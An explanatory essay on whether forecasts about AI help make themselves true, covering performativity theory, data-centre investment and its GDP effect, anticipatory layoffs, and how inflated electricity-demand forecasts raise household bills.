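Registering a forecast in advance lets outsiders check it later, but the check is less informative if the forecast helped to produce the result, for example by persuading investors to pay for data centres. By one estimate, that spending has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the stock market boom that came with it. Most impact forecasts predict that AI will make the economy more productive, and neither figure shows that it has. Forecasts of electricity demand have a more direct effect, because American utilities use them to decide which power stations to build, and these forecasts already raise some household bills.

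### From a bank run to Moore's law

Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, imagined a sound bank whose depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent. They rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. By his definition, the belief is false at first and becomes true because people act on it. Such mistakes are hard to correct, since whoever spread the rumour can point to the failed bank as proof. Merton also described the opposite, a "suicidal prophecy", which fails to come true because people act on it.

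The sociologist of finance Donald MacKenzie later distinguished four kinds of performativity, which Mäki (2013) quotes in *Performativity*. Performativity is "generic" if people use an economic model, "effective" if using it changes the economy, and "Barnesian", after the sociologist Barry Barnes, if using it makes the economy more like the model. "Counterperformativity" occurs when using the model makes the economy less like it. A minister who quotes PwC's $15.7 trillion forecast in a speech has used it, but the forecast has an effect only if somebody spends or decides differently as a result.

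MacKenzie's best-known example is the theory of how to price options, which are rights to buy or sell a share at a fixed price. In *Constructing a market, performing theory*, a history of Chicago's options exchange, he and Yuval Millo argue that the theory came to fit prices because traders used it and because markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate, not because it had discovered existing price patterns. The fit worsened again after the 1987 stock market crash, so adopting the theory did not make it permanently true.

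The term "performativity" has since become vague. *How Performativity Works Across Disciplines* (2026), which MacKenzie co-wrote, reviews 3,532 works with the word in their titles and asks what changes when performativity occurs. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) treats Barnesian performativity as a new name for Merton's idea. Mäki objects that saying "I promise" is enough to make a promise, whereas a published model changes nothing until people learn of it, believe it and act on it. Anyone who claims that a forecast made itself true should therefore be able to say who acted on it and what they did differently.

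The main idea in the sociology of expectations, as Barkett (2026) summarises it in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, is that promises about a new technology attract the money, talent and legitimacy that make those promises easier to keep. Barkett analyses 2024 essays by Sam Altman and Dario Amodei and finds that both men present advanced AI as inevitable and their own companies as indispensable. Barkett acknowledges that a close reading cannot show whether the essays persuaded anyone. It also cannot show whether anyone invested because of them.

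Moore's law is the standard example of a forecast that helped to make itself true. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed the interval to two years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes how the American chip industry built its shared plans around the trend. Companies and investors could prepare for the same dates, and each chipmaker expected to lose business if it fell behind. Moore called the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". But the trend also depended on engineers finding ways to shrink components. In 2015 Intel said the interval had stretched to about two and a half years, although the industry still wanted faster progress.

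### What happens when people believe the number

A simple equation shows how much belief can do for a forecast. Let *p* be the published forecast of growth and *y* the growth that follows:

y = a + bp

Here *a* is growth without any response to the forecast, and *b* is how much growth changes when the forecast rises by one percentage point. The forecast comes true if *y* equals *p*, and solving for *p* then gives *p* = *a*/(1 − *b*).

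If *a* is 1% and *b* is 0.5, the forecast that comes true is 2%, because announcing it adds one point to growth. Announcing 3% adds 1.5 points, so growth is 2.5%, which is higher than with the 2% forecast but still below the 3% announced. The table also shows a negative response, as when a central bank reacts to a forecast of fast growth by raising interest rates.

| Announced forecast | Growth if b = 0.5 | Growth if b = −0.5 |
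|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 2% | 2% | 0% |
| 3% | 2.5% | −0.5% |
| Forecast that comes true | 2% | 0.67% |

The forecaster's error is (1 − *b*) times the gap between the announced forecast and the one that would come true if announced. If *b* is 0.5, people's response to the forecast halves the error caused by any exaggeration, so an overconfident forecaster looks more skilful than the forecast justifies. The closer *b* is to 1, the less we can learn from an accurate forecast about how well the forecaster understands the economy.

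A forecaster who does not know *b* can find the right number by trial and error. If a forecast of 3% leads to growth of 2.5%, forecasting 2.5% next time leads to 2.25%, and the forecasts gradually approach 2%. Computer scientists face the same problem, which they call performative prediction, when they retrain a model on data that its earlier predictions have changed. *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives traffic forecasts as an example of predictions that can defeat themselves, since drivers avoid roads where they expect congestion.

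Real responses to a forecast are rarely linear. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved that a public forecast can still be correct when people react to it. The economist Oskar Morgenstern had thought that such reactions would necessarily invalidate economic forecasts. The proof requires outcomes to stay within fixed limits and to vary continuously with the forecast, so that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. On a square graph of outcomes against forecasts, an unbroken curve from the left edge to the right must meet the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast.

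*Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports the objection that this condition rarely holds in society. Suppose a government stimulates the economy only when forecasters expect growth below 2%, and growth is 3% with the stimulus and 1% without it. A forecast below 2% then leads to 3% growth, and a forecast of 2% or more leads to 1% growth, so no published forecast can be correct. Investors' reactions can also make more than one forecast correct. If they fund a boom only when forecasts reach 2%, and growth is 3% with the boom and 1% without it, a forecast of either 1% or 3% would come true.

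Later results differ on how often accurate forecasts are possible. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a correct public forecast may not exist even in well-behaved model economies, unless it uses only a very narrow class of data. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that accurate prediction is always possible, however people respond, but showed that it is often undesirable. In the investment example, a forecast of 1% is accurate but leaves everyone poorer than a forecast of 3% would.

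### Who is paying for the data centres

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. In October 2026 Fortune listed plans for that year totalling as much as $740 billion. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) includes Oracle and gives a projection of more than $800 billion for the five companies, up from $97 billion in 2020. It estimates that America's data-centre projects will require $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. That would average 3.6% of GDP a year, a larger share than the country's railway or telecommunications booms took.

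The companies have reasons to build that do not depend on published forecasts. In July 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that investing too little was much riskier than investing too much. If each company builds because it expects its rivals to build, all their expectations come true, even without a consultancy's report. Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, describes this race to be first as one of two ways AI supports the economy. The other is that hopes of future profits raise share prices, and shareholders spend some of their gains.

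Outsiders' forecasts probably matter more now that the companies need outside money. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the five companies' capital spending to exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time in 2026, and describes a shift towards leases, joint ventures and private lenders. A lender who doubts the forecasts can stop a project that depends on borrowing, but not one that a company funds from its own profits, so *b* has probably risen.

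### Growth from building AI and growth from using it

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Harvard economist Furman (2026) estimated the boom's effect on GDP by running the Federal Reserve's economic model with and without it. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. But Furman assumed that three-quarters of this spending went on imports, which do not add to American output. Higher interest rates also held back other investment, such as housing. The spending therefore raised GDP by only about 0.3%, and the rise in share prices added about as much again.

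A year earlier, Fortune (2025) had reported a much larger figure, Furman's calculation that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025. That figure does not subtract imports or allow for growth that would have happened anyway. Furman warned at the time that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices might have produced about half as much growth elsewhere in the economy. Similar figures still circulated. *BofA says you'll be 10x more productive with AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that in May 2026 the investment strategist Joachim Klement put technology's share of growth at 93%.

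Furman's 0.6% comes entirely from extra spending, not from AI making work faster. Even if forecasts had caused the whole boom, their effect would be less than a tenth of the 7% that Goldman Sachs expected AI to add to world output. Construction also stops adding to growth once it levels off. Furman estimates that if data-centre spending stayed at the level expected for late 2026, GDP would be about 0.45% higher by the end of 2028, and the gain would then stop growing.

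Gains from using AI are harder to find. Furman thinks they have begun but calls the signs "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues think the recent rise in US productivity growth mostly predates generative AI. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the apparent boom disappears after adjusting for the business cycle. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed American executives and found that many firms used AI, but not intensively. The executives already perceived larger gains than those measured, and they expected larger gains in future.

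One widely reported estimate of AI's effect so far is mostly a forecast. Lichtenberg contrasts Bank of America's "0.1% result so far" with the tenfold increase the bank thinks possible. But the low figure is based on Acemoglu's inputs and the high one on Aghion's work, so Lichtenberg is comparing two forecasts that use the same formula.

Construction could still help the productivity forecasts come true. If forecasts bring in money for computers that make AI better and cheaper, they will have contributed to the gains. But customers must also find uses worth paying for year after year, and a forecast has much less influence over that than over whether a company can borrow for a data centre. Klement calculated that the large cloud companies would need $2 to $5 trillion in extra annual revenue to earn a 10% return on their planned investment.

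### The share falls of autumn 2026

The Nasdaq Composite share index fell 5.5% on 5 November 2026, leaving it about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web. Chip companies' shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow construction. But on 17 November the chipmaker Nvidia reported that its quarterly revenue had doubled in a year, to $115.8 billion.

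Expectations can therefore move share prices down while revenue is still rising. The pessimism becomes self-fulfilling only if companies respond by building less, so changes to their 2027 spending plans will be better evidence of this than share prices. In Furman's model, if the building boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, US growth would be about half a percentage point lower the next year and a quarter of a point lower the year after. That would not be a recession, but the estimate may be too mild. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that the new forms of financing expose many investors to the same few tenants and make the risks harder to see.

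### Layoffs before the technology is ready

Employers can also act on a forecast before AI is able to do the work. In January 2026, Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan described in Harvard Business Review a survey of 1,006 executives. About 60% said their organisations had already cut staff in anticipation of AI, while only 2% reported large cuts because of AI they had introduced. A forecast of job losses can therefore appear to come true before AI has replaced anyone.

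Some of these cuts may have had other causes. Baslandze and colleagues found that firms' productivity gains seemed to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cutting costs, which is another reason to be cautious about attributing many layoffs to AI. Whatever the cause of a layoff, the work remains if AI cannot do it. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice system. It reversed the decision the next month, after the workers' union said call volumes were rising. A forecast that AI will replace workers can cause layoffs within weeks, but if the forecast is wrong, employers have to rehire or accept worse service.

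### The 1999 claim about the internet and coal

In 1999 the analyst Mark Mills estimated that the internet used about 8% of American electricity. The Greening Earth Society published his report, *The Internet Begins with Coal*. The Western Fuels Association, a cooperative that supplied coal to power companies, had created the society. Mills and his co-author Peter Huber repeated the claim that May in a Forbes article headlined "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming". They predicted that the digital economy could use half of the country's electricity within a decade.

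Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked the estimate later that year. They kept Mills's broad definition of the internet but replaced his assumptions with better data, which cut the total to about an eighth, or roughly 1% of US electricity. Mills and Huber had assumed that a typical computer and its accessories needed 1,000 watts, while a desktop computer and monitor of the time usually drew less than 200. In 2001 the laboratory estimated that all office and network equipment used about 2% of US electricity.

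Mills still presented his case to a House subcommittee in February 2000, at a hearing called "Kyoto and the Internet". Opponents of the Kyoto climate treaty could use his 8% figure to argue that limiting coal would hold back the new economy. The United States never ratified the treaty, but in 1997, two years before Mills's report, the Senate had already voted 95–0 against joining any agreement of that kind. Investment banks and newspapers also repeated the figure, particularly during California's power shortages in 2000 and 2001.

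Power companies built too many gas-fired stations in those years, and several went bankrupt. Newly opened electricity markets and cheap gas explain this better than Mills's report does. The extra stations did nothing to make his prediction come true. Electricity supply was not limiting the internet's growth, so having more power available did not lead people to buy more computers. The claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days had a similar result, since the fibre that companies laid did not create the traffic to fill it.

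### Data-centre forecasts and duplicate requests

Current forecasts have a firmer starting point. In December 2024, in a report Koomey co-wrote, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres had used 176 terawatt-hours (176 billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2023, three times as much as in 2014 and 4.4% of the country's total. The laboratory expected the figure to reach 325 to 580 terawatt-hours by 2028, a wide range for a forecast only four years ahead.

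Van Nieuwerburgh expects far more growth. He estimates that companies will complete 183 gigawatts of data centres by 2032, whereas the laboratory's highest figure for 2028 is equivalent to 66 gigawatts running continuously. At his rate of 170,000 households for every 200 megawatts, running all 183 gigawatts continuously would use as much electricity as 156 million average households, which is more households than the country has.

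Utilities base their forecasts partly on developers' requests to connect to the grid. A developer planning one 500-megawatt data centre may ask three utilities for power and build wherever it can connect first. If each utility counts the full request, their combined forecasts include 1,500 megawatts for that one data centre. Utilities forecast about 90 gigawatts of new data-centre demand by 2030, while market analysts estimated about 65 gigawatts. The consultancy Grid Strategies compared the two figures in November 2025 and concluded that the utilities' total was probably too high.

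Joe Dominguez, chief executive of the power company Constellation, told investors in May 2025 that people were overstating future demand. Constellation owns existing power stations that would compete with any new ones utilities built, so he had a reason to argue against building more. But events in Ohio support his claim. Data centres had requested about 30 gigawatts from the utility AEP Ohio when state regulators approved stricter terms in July 2025. Large new data centres would have to pay for at least 85% of the power they requested for up to 12 years, even if they used less. Requests then fell to about 13 gigawatts. Some of the 17-gigawatt drop may have come from real projects that moved to other states, but developers evidently were not willing to pay for all the power they had requested.

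A Texas law passed in June 2025 requires anyone seeking to connect 75 megawatts or more to disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state and pay at least $100,000 for a study of the connection. The disclosure helps officials find duplicate requests within Texas, but not requests the same developer has made in Ohio or Georgia.

### Who pays if demand falls short

A regulated utility earns a return on the money it invests, so it can profit from a high forecast that justifies new power stations. If the data centres are never built, regulators often let the utility recover the cost of the stations from its other customers. In December 2025 Georgia's regulators approved almost 10 gigawatts of new capacity for Georgia Power, mostly to serve data centres. Their staff had warned that the plan could add $20 or more to a household's monthly bill.

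Forecasts affect bills even sooner in the area run by PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC. PJM pays power stations in advance to be available, and uses a forecast of peak demand to decide how much capacity to buy. Its independent market monitor calculated that existing and expected data-centre demand added $9.3 billion to the cost of capacity for the year beginning in June 2025, so households were paying partly for unfinished data centres. This is much stronger evidence that forecasts have influence than a figure in a minister's speech, because PJM's rules base its purchases directly on the forecast.

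The purchase can also change how much electricity people use. High prices encourage companies to build power stations and customers to save power, so a forecast of a shortage can be partly self-defeating. But forecasts can also attract demand, because electricity now limits how fast the industry can grow, which it did not in 1999. Van Nieuwerburgh says that access to power and suitable sites has become as important to AI's expansion as better models and chips. If Georgia builds power stations for data centres, developers may choose Georgia for the power. That could make the state's forecast come true while the national forecast remains too high, since a data centre built in Georgia instead of Ohio does not add to national demand.

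Terms like Ohio's protect households better than a more careful forecast alone would, because developers bear some of the cost if they request more power than they need. The terms also make requests better evidence of future demand. But a gas-fired power station can run for 30 years or more, so a 12-year commitment leaves other customers exposed to the station's costs for most of its life.

### Do investors respond to forecasts or results?

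Sceptics can explain the AI boom without a self-fulfilling forecast. Investors who had read no economic forecasts could still have put money into AI because it is improving quickly and customers are paying for it. Carollo and colleagues report that companies producing AI models now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output. They also cite research showing that models can complete longer and longer software tasks, and that better algorithms make them about three times more efficient each year.

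The timing of the first share boom supports this view. Nvidia's shares rose 90% in the first quarter of 2023, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, as people rapidly adopted ChatGPT. Goldman Sachs published its forecast for world output at the end of that quarter, so the forecast cannot have caused the rise. Investors were responding to a product they could try, although they were still betting on future profits.

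Revenue can itself reflect expectations, however. About 93% of Nvidia's revenue comes from data centres, so its sales mostly measure how much other companies are spending in the hope of future demand. Payments from businesses that use AI in their ordinary work are better evidence of current demand, except when those businesses are start-ups spending investors' money. Data on prices and usage would also help. If companies kept expanding while existing data centres were half unused and the price of computing power fell, expectations would explain the expansion better than current demand.

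A forecast that contains an error could provide a cleaner test. An arithmetic mistake is unrelated to how good AI is, so if investment rose after someone published a mistaken forecast and fell after its correction, the forecast itself would be the likely cause. Researchers could also show different forecasts to randomly chosen firms and compare what they later invest. In a similar experiment on inflation, a random group of firms in a Bank of Italy survey received recent inflation figures, and the resulting differences in expectations affected their prices, borrowing and hiring. Researchers could use the same design to estimate *b* for AI. It would work less well for the few companies that do most of the building, because there are too few of them for a random comparison and they know more about AI than they could learn from most published forecasts.
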